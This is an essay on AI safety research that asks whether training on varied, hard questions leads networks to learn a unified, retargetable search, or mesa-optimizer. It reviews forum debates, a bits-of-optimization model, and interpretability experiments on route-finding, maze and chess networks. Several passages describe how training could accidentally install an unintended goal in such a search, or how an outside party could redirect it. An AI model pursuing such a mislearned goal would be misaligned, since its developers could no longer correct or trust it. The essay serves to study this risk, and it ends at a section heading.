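# Does training on ever-harder questions select for unified search?

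## The argument and its five premises

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Part of the field asks what kind of procedure a neural network learns during training, since two networks with the same test scores can behave very differently outside the test. One argument starts with question answering. A model that faces a narrow set of questions can rely on heuristics, which are learned rules that each map some feature of a question directly to part of an answer and work only on a limited range of questions. According to the argument, heuristics stop being good enough as the questions become more varied and difficult, and training then produces a single general search procedure, which takes a problem as input and finds an answer that satisfies it. Such a procedure can work toward any goal someone gives it, so a system built only to answer questions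 could end up with the planning machinery of an agent.

For example, suppose a model has to give directions between any two corners of a city. It could store thousands of regularities of the form "from this corner, turn north for destinations up there". Or it could store a map and run a route-finder, which finds a path between any two points and would also work on a map of another city. The two methods might give directions that look identical on everyday trips. But if the car has to leave its route, the route-finder computes a new path from wherever the car is, while the stored regularities may not cover that corner.

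Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran roughly this test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. The model trained on shortest paths gave the true shortest path for 97% of trips it had not seen, and 99% of its routes were valid. They then replaced some of its turns with random legal ones. A proper route-finder would still have produced valid routes every time, but only 69% of the model's routes were valid when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, and 8% when the chance was 10%.

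A related model, trained on random routes through the same streets, did far better, with 97% of its routes staying valid when half the turns were random. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate street map inside this model. They could read off the car's current position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections, compared with 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model. They also found an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which they call a goal compass, that favours legal moves in that direction. When they removed it, the model still made legal moves but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

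So the random-walk model falls somewhere between the two pictures. It has a real map, but it steers by compass bearing, a heuristic that doesn't involve comparing whole routes. The variety of its training walks may not fully explain why its map is better, because it also had many more weights and about thirty times as many training sequences. Size alone can't explain the difference, since an equally large model trained on slightly perturbed shortest paths also had a poor map, but the amount of data may be part of the reason.

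### Training, forward passes and written reasoning

A neural network is a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training begins with random weights. An algorithm runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the network produces whole answers, a checker scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished network runs in either case, which is why people can argue about whether that procedure is a search.

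A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass has a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question is. It can do many computations in parallel, but the limit on sequential steps matters for search, which often needs the result of one step before it can choose the next.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on how many elementary operations Google's Gemma 3 models can perform in a row within a single pass. The bounds were about 4,500 for the smallest model they analysed and about 11,700 for the largest. A model may use far fewer, but these limits leave room for a modest search. However, under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve all planning problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues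 take this to suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single pass.

Written reasoning gets around the limit. The model writes intermediate text before its answer, and each new token (a word or piece of a word) becomes input to the next pass, so a thousand tokens of reasoning give a thousand passes in sequence. Accuracy depends on this text, at least on hard mathematics. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that erasing the reasoning of open models before they answered competition-style problems lowered accuracy by between 0.52 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing all the reasoning.

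A learned search could therefore run inside one forward pass or across pages of written reasoning, provided the trained network itself does the searching. A chess program that wraps hand-written search code around a network does not count as learned search.

### Varied questions and difficult questions

The phrase "ever-harder questions" combines two things that training can change separately. Task diversity is the number of kinds of question in the training data. Difficulty is either the number of dependent steps a question needs or how rarely the current model answers it correctly.

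The training system in *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) varies diversity and difficulty separately. It consists of 400 small programs, each with its own difficulty setting, that generate problems of one kind (sorting a list, filling in a Sudoku, finding an antiderivative) and check the answers. Adding another program raises diversity, while lengthening the lists that the model must sort raises difficulty in the sense of dependent steps. The system raises a program's difficulty automatically once the model gets 90% of the problems at the current hardest level right.

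Question difficulty has to be adjusted as training proceeds because reinforcement learning updates depend on the differences between good and bad attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts succeed, or all of them fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. A question far beyond the model's current ability therefore creates no pressure toward search or anything else. Questions have to be hard for the model at its current stage of training, but it must occasionally solve them. Industrial practice seems consistent with this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a 501-billion-parameter model and a reinforcement learning run of more than 100 million attempts, defines difficulty relative to the model in training and treats diversity as a separate matter.

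### Where the argument comes from

The argument usually starts from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They observed that training is a search through possible weights, and asked when it would find a network that itself searches. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer.

They first distinguish two ways a network can come to solve a problem. Training can build well-tuned heuristics into the weights in advance, or the network can search for a solution when it meets the problem. For many models of the time, they expected training to favor heuristics, because developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it. They thought more diverse problems would shift the advantage to search, because a heuristic has to work across all of them, whereas a search only needs to solve the current one. They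 supported this with a small mathematical model that counts bits of optimization. Their other main argument was that compression favors search, because instructions for searching can be much shorter than a list of everything the search would find. For example, a maze-solving program can be much shorter than the solution to a long maze.

They also gave reasons why it might not happen. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it can produce search only if partial versions of it already help. A penalty on running time would favor stored heuristics over search. They presented no experiments because they expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

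Most of that discussion concerned reinforcement learning. A reader commenting on the forum version by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues pointed out that an oracle (a system that only predicts or answers) could also become a mesa-optimizer if its training data were diverse enough. The reader thought this was counterintuitive and easy for AI developers to overlook. This claim about oracles is the version at issue here.

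Three years later, the alignment researcher johnswentworth restated the case in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022). It describes search as something like the way people plan a trip to the grocery store. They notice that their calendar is tight, pick a free slot, and only then choose a shop near wherever they will be. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle likewise breaks down into shorter routes between cities on the way. Many sceptics had instead pictured search as listing complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, and had reasonably concluded that training would never favour anything so wasteful.

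On this account, a general-purpose search is anything that takes a problem or goal from a broad class and returns a plan that achieves it. Such a search is retargetable, meaning that changing only the goal input makes it plan for a different goal. Heuristics guide the search and keep it fast. Many of them depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal (a tight calendar constrains a dentist's appointment as much as a shopping trip), so one search can reuse them for many purposes. Because a search runs repeatedly on its own subproblems, a version that accepts any goal is more useful than one with a fixed goal built in.

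Ivan Vendrov, who had previously argued that gradient descent does not select for inner search, replied that the post had substantially shifted this view, but raised two objections to the case for such selection. First, standard training favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring short descriptions. Second, the self-calling structure only helps in networks that feed their output back into themselves, which ordinary transformers do not do within a pass. Written reasoning has since given transformers a loop of that sort, which considerably weakens the second objection but not the first.

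### The premises

The argument needs five premises, but neither text presents it as a series of separate claims. A reader can easily accept the whole argument because one part sounds right.

1. Coverage: no affordable set of heuristics answers a sufficiently varied range of questions. For routes, this would mean that no network of realistic size could store enough regularities for every city, closure and detour.
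2. Compression: a general search is a shorter description of the required behaviour than the heuristics that would give the same answers. "Shorter" refers to description length, the number of bits needed to write a procedure down.
3. Simplicity bias: among the procedures that fit the training data, training tends to settle on the one with the shorter description.
4. Learnability: as questions get harder, training finds the search and not a shortcut. A shortcut is a heuristic that scores well on the training questions and fails once some incidental regularity in them is gone.
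5. Unity: the result is one retargetable search that serves many kinds of question, as opposed to a route-finder here and an unrelated equation-solver there.

If Coverage held without exception, Compression and Simplicity bias would hardly matter, because a network that answered everything could not be running on heuristics alone, whether or not training favored short descriptions. Thane Ruthenis came close to saying this in a comment on johnswentworth's post, arguing that when failure on unfamiliar problems is fatal, there is direct pressure toward generality, not just a bias toward it. But the word "affordable" limits the premise, since a very large network can hold a very large number of heuristics. Where the network has room for either solution, the argument needs both Compression and Simplicity bias, because a search procedure's shortness is no advantage if training is indifferent to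 length.

Learnability can fail even when the premises before it are true, because small improvements may never reach the best procedure. The taxi model trained on shortest paths is limited evidence of this. A route-finder would have scored perfectly on its training data, but training produced a model that scored 97% and performed badly when detours were introduced. However, a single city may be too narrow a test to satisfy Coverage, so it is hard to tell from this one result which premise failed.

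Unity is the premise that people most often leave unstated. A network with separate searches for chess, routes and proofs would contain plenty of learned search, but none of it would be available for a new goal in a new domain.

The whole argument first appeared without empirical evidence. The forum essay *Searching for Search* acknowledges this, saying that researchers have very little idea what algorithms to expect neural networks to learn.

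### What it would mean for systems that answer questions

According to johnswentworth, three things follow if general-purpose search emerges. First, a system's ability might jump suddenly if it accumulates many widely useful heuristics and then acquires the search that can combine them, because it would improve at many tasks at once. Second, if the search has a goal input that researchers can locate, they might be able to write in their own goal. Third, there is a relatively high chance that the system will have agent-like internal structure, with a reusable search module that takes an explicit objective. Being able to redirect the search is both an opportunity and a danger, because something other than its developers might redirect it too. Both the opportunity and the danger depend heavily on Unity.

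Hubinger and colleagues drew a practical suggestion from the link between diversity and search, which was to keep the tasks restricted. Developers could build many narrow services that together do what one general system would do. Current practice runs the other way. Reflection AI put a single model through reinforcement learning that covered software engineering, mathematics and science, web search and professional office work, among other things. There is a good commercial reason for it. Zeng and colleagues found that adding more kinds of training problem steadily improved performance on kinds the model had never practised. Training on all 400 raised a small model's average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, while continuing its original training gained 0.49 points for more than three times the computation. A developer who restricted the tasks would be giving that up.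 (Higher scores on unfamiliar problems do not by themselves show that the model has learned to search, for the same reason that good directions did not show it in Manhattan.)

Even if all five premises are true, a network that searches may not be an agent with aims. A route-finder receives its destination with each request and keeps nothing of it afterwards. A network that takes each question as the goal of its search could likewise have no goal between questions. The 2019 worry also requires an objective that the network carries from one input to the next. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that they *assume* search brings enough structure to expect coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. A commenter on the forum version of their paper doubted that trained systems would divide cleanly into capabilities and an objective, given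 that humans don't seem to.

If the premises hold, the result would be a search with a slot for a goal. The goal might come from the user's question, or from the instruction of a developer who has turned the question-answerer into an assistant. Training might also put a goal there by accident. In the 2019 example, an agent is trained to reach doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. Testing it with blue doors and red objects that are not doors may show that it learned to reach red things instead.

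## What separates search from heuristics

People who disagree about whether training produces search often mean different things by the word. Under johnswentworth's definition, given earlier, any process that takes in a goal and returns a plan counts as search, however it works inside. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, defines search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one. On his definition, the more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is.

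Vendrov took the idea from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), which splits optimization into two kinds. A selection process can try any option in a space of possibilities and get a score for each, and only its final output matters. A control process gets one run, like a heat-seeking missile that steers by its sensors along a single path. The missile may carry a simple model of where its target is and still steer by formula, without comparing options. The two kinds can also nest. A chess program gets only one attempt at a game, but it compares many moves internally before making each one.

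The 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues is of the same kind as Vendrov's. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. Behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimizer, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimizing anything. In the comments on Vendrov's post, johnswentworth argued that the case for learned search needs only the broader notion of general problem solving. This seems right for the Compression premise, because any general problem solver could replace a long list of answers, however it works inside. The argument is less convincing for the worry that a network might have its own objective, because that worry is about what is inside the network.

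### Six hard cases

Two of the standard test cases are Gauss-Jordan elimination and A*. Gauss-Jordan elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous linear equations, removes one variable at a time until the answer is left. A* is a route-finding algorithm that keeps a list of places it has reached. For each place, it adds the distance travelled to a guess at the distance remaining, often the straight-line distance, and it extends the route with the lowest total.

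| Case | Takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan | Compares many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Not at any realistic size | No |
| Thermostat | No, its only goals are temperatures | No |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | Disputed | No |
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes, over many steps |
| A* route-finding | Yes | Yes |
| Person planning a shopping trip | Yes | Hardly |

Vendrov and johnswentworth both count A* and gradient descent as search, but for different reasons. Vendrov counts them because they typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. johnswentworth counts them because they accept a very wide range of objectives or endpoints, and argues that almost none of the work in gradient descent comes from scoring candidates, since the gradient already gives the direction to move in. The two disagree when the number of steps is small. Vendrov wouldn't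 call five steps of gradient descent over a billion numbers very search-like, because most of the result comes from whatever set the starting point.

johnswentworth and Vendrov disagree most about the shopping trip, johnswentworth's model case of search. Vendrov thinks that when people solve problems, they directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstraction and analogy for the rest, so they are not very search-like. A commenter, Leon Lang, pointed out that even on a shopping trip, something has to go through a list of shops to find the open ones. johnswentworth replied that trying out candidates is fine once the problem is small but hopeless on large problems, so most of the work lies in reducing a large problem to small ones.

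Another commenter complained that the input-output definition was broad enough to include lookup tables. The reply was that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That rules out any table someone could build, but an impossibly large one with an entry for every goal would still qualify. A thermostat does not search, even though it has an explicit goal that anyone can change by turning a dial, so a changeable goal is not enough to make something a search.

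Gauss-Jordan elimination is the hardest case to classify. It solves any solvable system of linear equations without comparing alternatives, and Vendrov found it strange to call that a search. Oliver Sourbut raised the same objection about matrix inversion, which can fit a line to data in one calculation. Sourbut calls such methods powerful heuristics and says the search happens in the thinking around them, when a person recognises the type of problem, remembers matrix inversion, and judges whether it will work. If the data had too many dimensions, the person would reject it and think of something else. Sourbut seems right that the calculation itself isn't a search, but "heuristic" is an odd name for a procedure that gives the exact answer to every problem of its kind.

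Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, suggested replacing the word "search" with "general-purpose planning", then conceded that "planning" had unwanted associations too. johnswentworth wanted to keep the association with A* and similar algorithms because they don't list whole plans and throw out the bad ones. Turner ended up confused about what the post was arguing.

So a good part of the dispute is about the word "search". Both writers think that listing plans and scoring each one is too wasteful for a trained network. They differed over whether training favours a compact general problem solver or a bundle of heuristics, and that question remains however "search" is defined. Counting candidates is also an awkward test for search because, as Vendrov noticed, an infinitely efficient search would never consider a bad option and so would hardly count as search.

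A workable definition of search is a process that takes a problem as input and finds an answer by comparing candidates or solving subproblems. This covers a shopping trip as well as A*, and it excludes lookup tables and thermostats. Gauss-Jordan elimination is a borderline case. Removing a variable leaves a smaller problem, but the method follows a set sequence of steps and never compares alternatives.

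### Four ways to answer a question

A model can solve a problem in at least four ways: memorising answers, applying narrow heuristics, running a direct algorithm, or searching. Discussions of learned search tend to contrast only memorising with generalising, and to treat anything that generalises as search. Suppose a city is a perfect grid of two-way streets. A model could memorise a route for every pair of corners, or use narrow heuristics, such as heading north from the station for anything uptown. It could also subtract the start's coordinates from the destination's and get "three blocks east, five blocks north". This direct algorithm works for every pair of corners and never considers an alternative. If the city then closes streets at random, subtraction no longer gives usable routes, and the model needs a search that can look for a way around.

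*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network that learned a direct algorithm. The network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Although it trained only on short strings, it sometimes learned to answer correctly for strings of any length. It first fitted a tree to the training data and only later generalised. The general solution is to remember a single bit and flip it each time the network reads a one, which involves no goal and no comparison of alternatives.

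Evidence that varied training prevents memorisation is fairly easy to find, but it only shows that training favours something general, which may not be search. If the questions have a direct solution, the network can generalise perfectly without building a search. The argument is stronger for a broad mixture of real-world goals, for which nobody knows a direct method.

Narrow heuristics and direct algorithms can be hard to tell apart from outside, but they differ in how briefly they can be described. In *Mathematical Informatics* (2026), a program P admits an f-succinct algorithm if P implements some algorithm A with size(A) ≤ f(size(P)), where f sets how much shorter the description has to be. A list of all a neural network's matrices describes it completely, but is about as long as the program and explains nothing. A million-weight network that tracks whether a count is odd or even has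 a one-line description, whereas one built from ten thousand unrelated rules of thumb does not. A search can also have a short description, so succinctness doesn't separate search from a direct algorithm.

### Whether heuristics are all there is

The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024) argues for the opposing view. It defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function learned from the training data. For example, a heuristic might add to a "dog" signal when signals for dog ears and a dog snout are both present. Each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. Its guess is that a single forward pass might break down into between a thousand and a million heuristics.

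The essay argues that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of what networks compute, and that networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The author is less confident that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond. The evidence includes OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello, which predicts legal moves using many local rules. The author also warns that researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complex structures, so the evidence is likely to favour heuristics.

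The essay concedes that language models may well search or plan, and proposes only that we think of the search as made of heuristics. This concession settles most of the disagreement between the two sides. A computer can run A* even though it consists of logic gates, each simpler than any heuristic in the essay. The essay also counts any arithmetic operation as a "heuristic", which makes the category wider than rules that work only on a limited range of questions.

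The author admits that almost anything can be broken down into heuristics if their number is unlimited, which makes some versions of the hypothesis unfalsifiable. The author falls back on the claim that humans will at least be able to understand the pieces. One reader replied that this doesn't follow, because a computer is hard to understand even though it is built from simple logic gates. The reader suggested adding limits that could turn out to be wrong, such as each heuristic depending on fewer than five others or passing on no more than 30 bits.

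The hypothesis is hard to test without such limits, as an exchange about ciphers shows. GPT-4, now an old model, was asked to decode text in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It did best on shifts of 13, by far the most common in its training data, as expected if it relied on stored rules. But it also did better on shifts of one than their rarity would suggest, and a reader took this as a sign of a general procedure. The essay's author replied that a set of small rules (a to b, b to c) that combine only a few times would produce the same pattern, though the two explanations may describe the same mechanism.

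The essay also quotes a much riskier version of the idea from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah expected heuristics to become more general as systems grow more powerful, but not to separate into an objective, a model of the world and a search. If researchers found those parts and could swap one without disturbing the others, this prediction would be wrong.

### A spectrum between them

In the comments on his own post, Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree. *Searching for Search* suggests a way to measure the degree. Finding one solution among 2^N candidates counts as N bits of optimization, and one can ask where those bits come from. Suppose a network must pick one plan from a million, which takes about 20 bits. If learned heuristics propose ten plans and the network compares those ten, the comparison supplies about 3.3 bits and the heuristics supply the other 16.6. In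 the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), an earlier post by johnswentworth, Shah similarly argued that whether a model considers ten plans or even a million, the result depends mostly on which plans it came up with.

Human experts seem to get many of their bits by shrinking the space of possibilities before they start comparing options. Chess masters do this by grouping pieces into familiar patterns, which also lets them remember positions from real games better than novices do. *Searching for Search* notes that this advantage disappears on random boards.

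Language models can represent more than one possible continuation at once. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to rhyme with "grab it". Both "rabbit" and "habit" were active inside the model before it began the next line. It normally ended the line on "rabbit", but when researchers suppressed that word, it ended on "habit". In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues used a statistical method and found that models retain information about correct continuations that they do not use. Neither result shows a model scoring the options against each other, which Vendrov's definition requires.

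A chess network can contain working look-ahead and still choose its move by a learned preference. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that picks moves, without the hand-written search code that normally surrounds it, and read out the move each layer would have played. In 8,648 puzzle positions, a middle layer had the winning move and the final output did not. The network was still looking ahead in these positions, and its representations of future moves still influenced its choice, but later layers had shifted toward safer play. Steering the network away from safer play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

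One forum commenter expected models to move along this spectrum as they improve, relying on search for more and more tasks as their heuristics stop applying, until perhaps they use it for everything. Another had doubted that there was much in between, because a model that searches only over chess moves lacks the most important properties of general-purpose search. The two are talking about different scales. One is how much comparing a network does, and the other, which is the one that matters for unity, is the range of problems that one search can handle. A network can do a lot of comparing within one narrow domain, as may be true of the Sokoban-playing network that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) calls a mesa-optimizer.

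### Testing for unified search

A future answer can be readable from a network's internal activity even if the network didn't plan it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. An observer could predict its later outputs from its internal activity, although it plans nothing. They count something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" because "accountant" is coming. In Qwen models that had got such sentences right, switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Tests for unified search need interventions of this kind.

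The most direct test is to change only the goal and see whether the plan changes to suit it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on a network trained to find cheese in mazes. They found 11 internal channels that track the cheese. Raising a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, often sent the network to a different part of the maze. Control was only partial. The edit sometimes had no effect, and it was harder to redirect the network to places far from the route to the top-right corner, where the cheese had been in training. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels. The result shows that the network has a goal input researchers can change, but that isn't enough to show search, since a thermostat has one too. The network might be comparing routes or following something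 like the goal compass in the Manhattan model.

It also matters how much performance drops when the goal changes. A commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with very specialised rules for judging who is winning. If someone gave it a new goal about its number of pawns, those rules and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The search would still run, but much less well. To a similar objection about A*, johnswentworth replied that a general search can generate new heuristics and keep many of the old ones.

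Experimenters also have to know which goal they are changing. Shah distinguished a system that sends subgoals to a search subroutine from a system that is itself a single search with one goal. johnswentworth meant the first kind and proposed changing only the outermost call to the subroutine. Editing an inner call would change one step of the plan but not its final goal.

Another test is to give the network more computation on the same question. A lookup table gains nothing from it, and a direct algorithm usually gains nothing once it has finished, whereas a search can keep improving its answer by considering more options. Sandmann and colleagues rated the moves Leela favoured at each depth, and the rating rose from 993 after layer 5 to 1,082 after layer 10 and 2,268 at the full network's output. This rise isn't enough to show search, because each layer has its own weights, so going deeper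 adds learned knowledge as well as computing time. Written reasoning allows a better test because the same weights run again for every token. Even there, a drop in accuracy after the reasoning is erased isn't enough to show search, since a long calculation that considers no alternatives would suffer just as much.

The last test, which bears most directly on Unity, is whether the same internal machinery serves unrelated kinds of question. Researchers test this by tracing circuits, the parts of a network that account for its behaviour on a given task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, and found 17 components common to all of them. This overlap does not establish unity, because 14 of the 17 were large blocks that probably serve general functions such as storing facts, and two tasks can use the same block for different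 purposes. At the level of single neurons, the circuits were much more specific to each task.

A single task can also involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 32 variants of four tasks and found pairs in which neither variant's circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. It found no such pairs for arithmetic or sequence completion, so a change of wording doesn't always involve a different mechanism. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that planning and factual recall rely on different computations within the same model. This doesn't count against Unity, since recalling a fact requires no search. A test of Unity has to compare kinds of question that each seem to need search, such as finding routes and finding proofs. If disabling one mechanism ruined performance on both but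 left factual recall intact, and writing a new goal into that mechanism redirected the network's answers on both, that would be strong evidence of a unified search.

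## Coverage: too many questions for stored rules

The Coverage premise is that heuristics alone can't keep up with sufficiently varied questions. The closest thing to a derivation of it is a small mathematical model by Hubinger and colleagues, which treats bits of optimization as a limited resource. A training run can use them to tune heuristics or to build a search that contributes bits of its own every time it runs.

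It isn't obvious what a bit means for a training run. In the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, one reader suggested counting bits by the share of possible weight settings that do at least as well as the trained network. If one setting in 2^1,000 does that well, training has supplied 1,000 bits.

### The bits model

Suppose an environment contains N different instances, and each needs a completely distinct policy (a rule for choosing what to do). Training supplies P bits in total, a number roughly proportional to the number of training steps. A learned search contributes x bits to whichever instance the network is facing, and building it costs f(x) bits. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning heuristics, and training has to spread them over all N instances. The search avoids this division because it runs afresh on each instance.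 Each instance therefore receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest, subject to f(x) ≤ P.

Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. If, for example, P = 1,000,000 and f(x) = 100x², each extra bit of search uses more of P than the one before. The best x is N/200, until f(x) reaches P.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Bits per instance with search | Bits per instance without search |
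|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

With 1,000 instances, search is hardly worth building. With 10,000, it supplies 40% of the bits, and with 20,000, the whole training budget goes into search, leaving none for heuristics. Beyond 20,000, x stays at 100, while a network that relied on heuristics alone would keep getting worse, until at a million instances it had one bit for each.

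These figures show which mixture is best, but the Coverage argument is that heuristics alone would fail. Testing that requires adding a pass mark to the model. Suppose solving an instance takes 90 bits. Heuristics alone supply 100 bits per instance when there are 10,000 instances, which is enough, but only 50 when there are 20,000. If the developer then doubles the training budget, they supply 100 again and pass. A developer who trains for longer whenever the data gets more varied could keep heuristics above the pass mark indefinitely. A search would still improve the total, but the network could pass without one. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "affordable" in the premise.

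Hubinger and colleagues note in a footnote that x has a ceiling, because a network can do only so much computation when it runs. The ceiling is very low for a search that lists candidates and picks the best, since getting x bits this way takes 2^x candidates. Five bits takes 32 candidates, and 50 bits takes about a quadrillion. A search that splits the problem into ten smaller choices, with 32 options for each, gets the same 50 bits from 320 candidates. The larger values in the table are therefore realistic only for a search that works through subproblems, as johnswentworth's does.

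A more damaging objection concerns how much optimization it takes to build the search. The model assumes that this amount, f(x), hardly depends on N, on the grounds that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same in any environment. One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* said this sounded "blatantly false", because any practical search relies on built-in knowledge of its domain, and building in that knowledge takes optimization too. The reply conceded that f(x) varies, but maintained that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need, and much less in how hard that optimization is to provide. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the exchange ended without agreement.

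The conclusion depends on this point, which the commenter presented as a nitpick. Suppose the cost of search grows in proportion to the number of instances, so that f(x) = 0.1Nx², which matches the earlier formula at N = 1,000. The best x is then 5 in every row of the table, and search adds 2.5 bits whether there are 1,000 instances or 20,000, so diversity no longer favors search. It does so only if most of the search machinery can be reused across domains, which means the model for the first premise implicitly assumes part of the fifth, Unity.

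### When questions share rules

The assumption that every instance needs a completely distinct policy is just as strong. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N, the number of instances, is vague, since one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. A million Sudoku puzzles have a million different solutions, but the same few techniques solve a great many of them, so it's hard to say whether N is a million or closer to one.

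If the 20,000 instances in the last row of the table fall into 1,000 kinds, and the members of each kind share all their rules, then the relevant N is 1,000 and the best x goes back to 5. Another commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* thought something like this had already happened with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text predictor, which did well at many tasks with the single policy of predicting the next word. The commenter suggested that adding tasks can then have the opposite effect to the one in the model, because the work done in training becomes more valuable when every task benefits from it.

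Sharing helps heuristics less if it is only partial. Suppose shared rules can supply at most 40 bits toward each instance, and the rest is specific to the instance. Training uses 40,000 bits on the shared rules for the 1,000 kinds, which leaves 960,000 for 20,000 separate instances. Its best option is to put all of that into a search that adds about 98 bits per instance, for a total of 138. Tuning heuristics instead would give a total of 88. Questions obviously have a lot in common, but the case for heuristics requires the shared part to be most of what it takes to answer them.

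A small number of shared rules can cover a huge number of questions when the rules combine. To add two ten-digit numbers, a network could use one rule for each pair of digits, with and without a carry from the column to the right. For example, 7 and 5 with no carry gives 2, carry 1. These 200 rules cover 10^20 different sums, so a large number of possible questions doesn't by itself rule out stored rules. In the bits model, the relevant N is much closer to the number of rules than to the number of sums.

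This works because each rule needs only a single carry from the other columns and stays correct whatever else happens in them. Other problems are harder to split into separate parts, and a family of logic puzzles mentioned by the first commenter shows the difference. Each puzzle lists conditions on variables that can be true or false, and the task is to find values that satisfy them all. In the easy version, known as Horn-SAT, the conditions have the form "if A and B are true, then C is true", or forbid certain variables from all being true together. A solver can start with everything false and make a variable true only when some condition forces it to. It never has to undo a change, and it ends with either a solution or a proof that none exists.

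The general version also allows conditions such as "at least one of A, B and C is true". Making A true satisfies that condition, but it may also rule out every solution to the puzzle, and this may not become clear until many steps later. The solver then has to go back and try B. Heuristics can still help choose which variable to try first, and good choices save a lot of work. But a rule based on a few variables at a time can't guarantee that a choice won't rule out every solution. Stored rules combine well only when each step is correct regardless of the rest.

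Search takes little compute when a problem splits into subproblems that the network can solve almost separately. Stored rules also combine well under those conditions, which complicates the argument. Search has its clearest advantage on intermediate problems, which do split up but where the right way to split them depends on the case.

### Whether heuristics could be enough for anything

The same commenter claimed more boldly on the forum that "just heuristics" are enough for arbitrarily good performance. Another reader replied with a game designed to defeat heuristics. It uses SHA-256, a standard scrambling function whose output changes unpredictably with any change to its input. On each turn, the player adds an A or a B to a string, and the function then scrambles the whole string. The player wins if the first bit of the string is 1 after ten turns.

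The starting string gives no clue about which letters to choose. But a player who can compute the function and try out whole sequences of letters will find a winning one almost at once, because about half of them win. The counterexample needs a random starting string, because a game that starts from an empty string has only 1,024 possible sequences, and a modest table could hold them all. The commenter accepted the counterexample and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted having no definition of realistic. Later the commenter wondered whether a network might get some accuracy even on the random version.

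Few questions that people ask resemble this game, so it only shows that Coverage holds somewhere. Chess is a better test. Hubinger and colleagues had argued that tuned heuristics alone don't scale in chess and Go, since the best programs wrapped hand-written search code around a network. The commenter objected that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for these games, would still be very good without its search code and would keep improving with a larger network. According to the reply, the bare network played at about International Master level, one title below grandmaster, which is very strong but not superhuman.

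Both sides could accept that figure. It suggests that a single pass through a network can handle far more positions than anyone could list, which counts against Coverage. But the person replying suspected that the bare network was already doing some search internally, in which case its strength is no evidence about heuristics. The commenter predicted that even if a network does search, a larger one trained in the same way might stop searching, because it would have room for enough heuristics. The argument for learned search implies nearly the opposite.

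### Novel questions and rare ones

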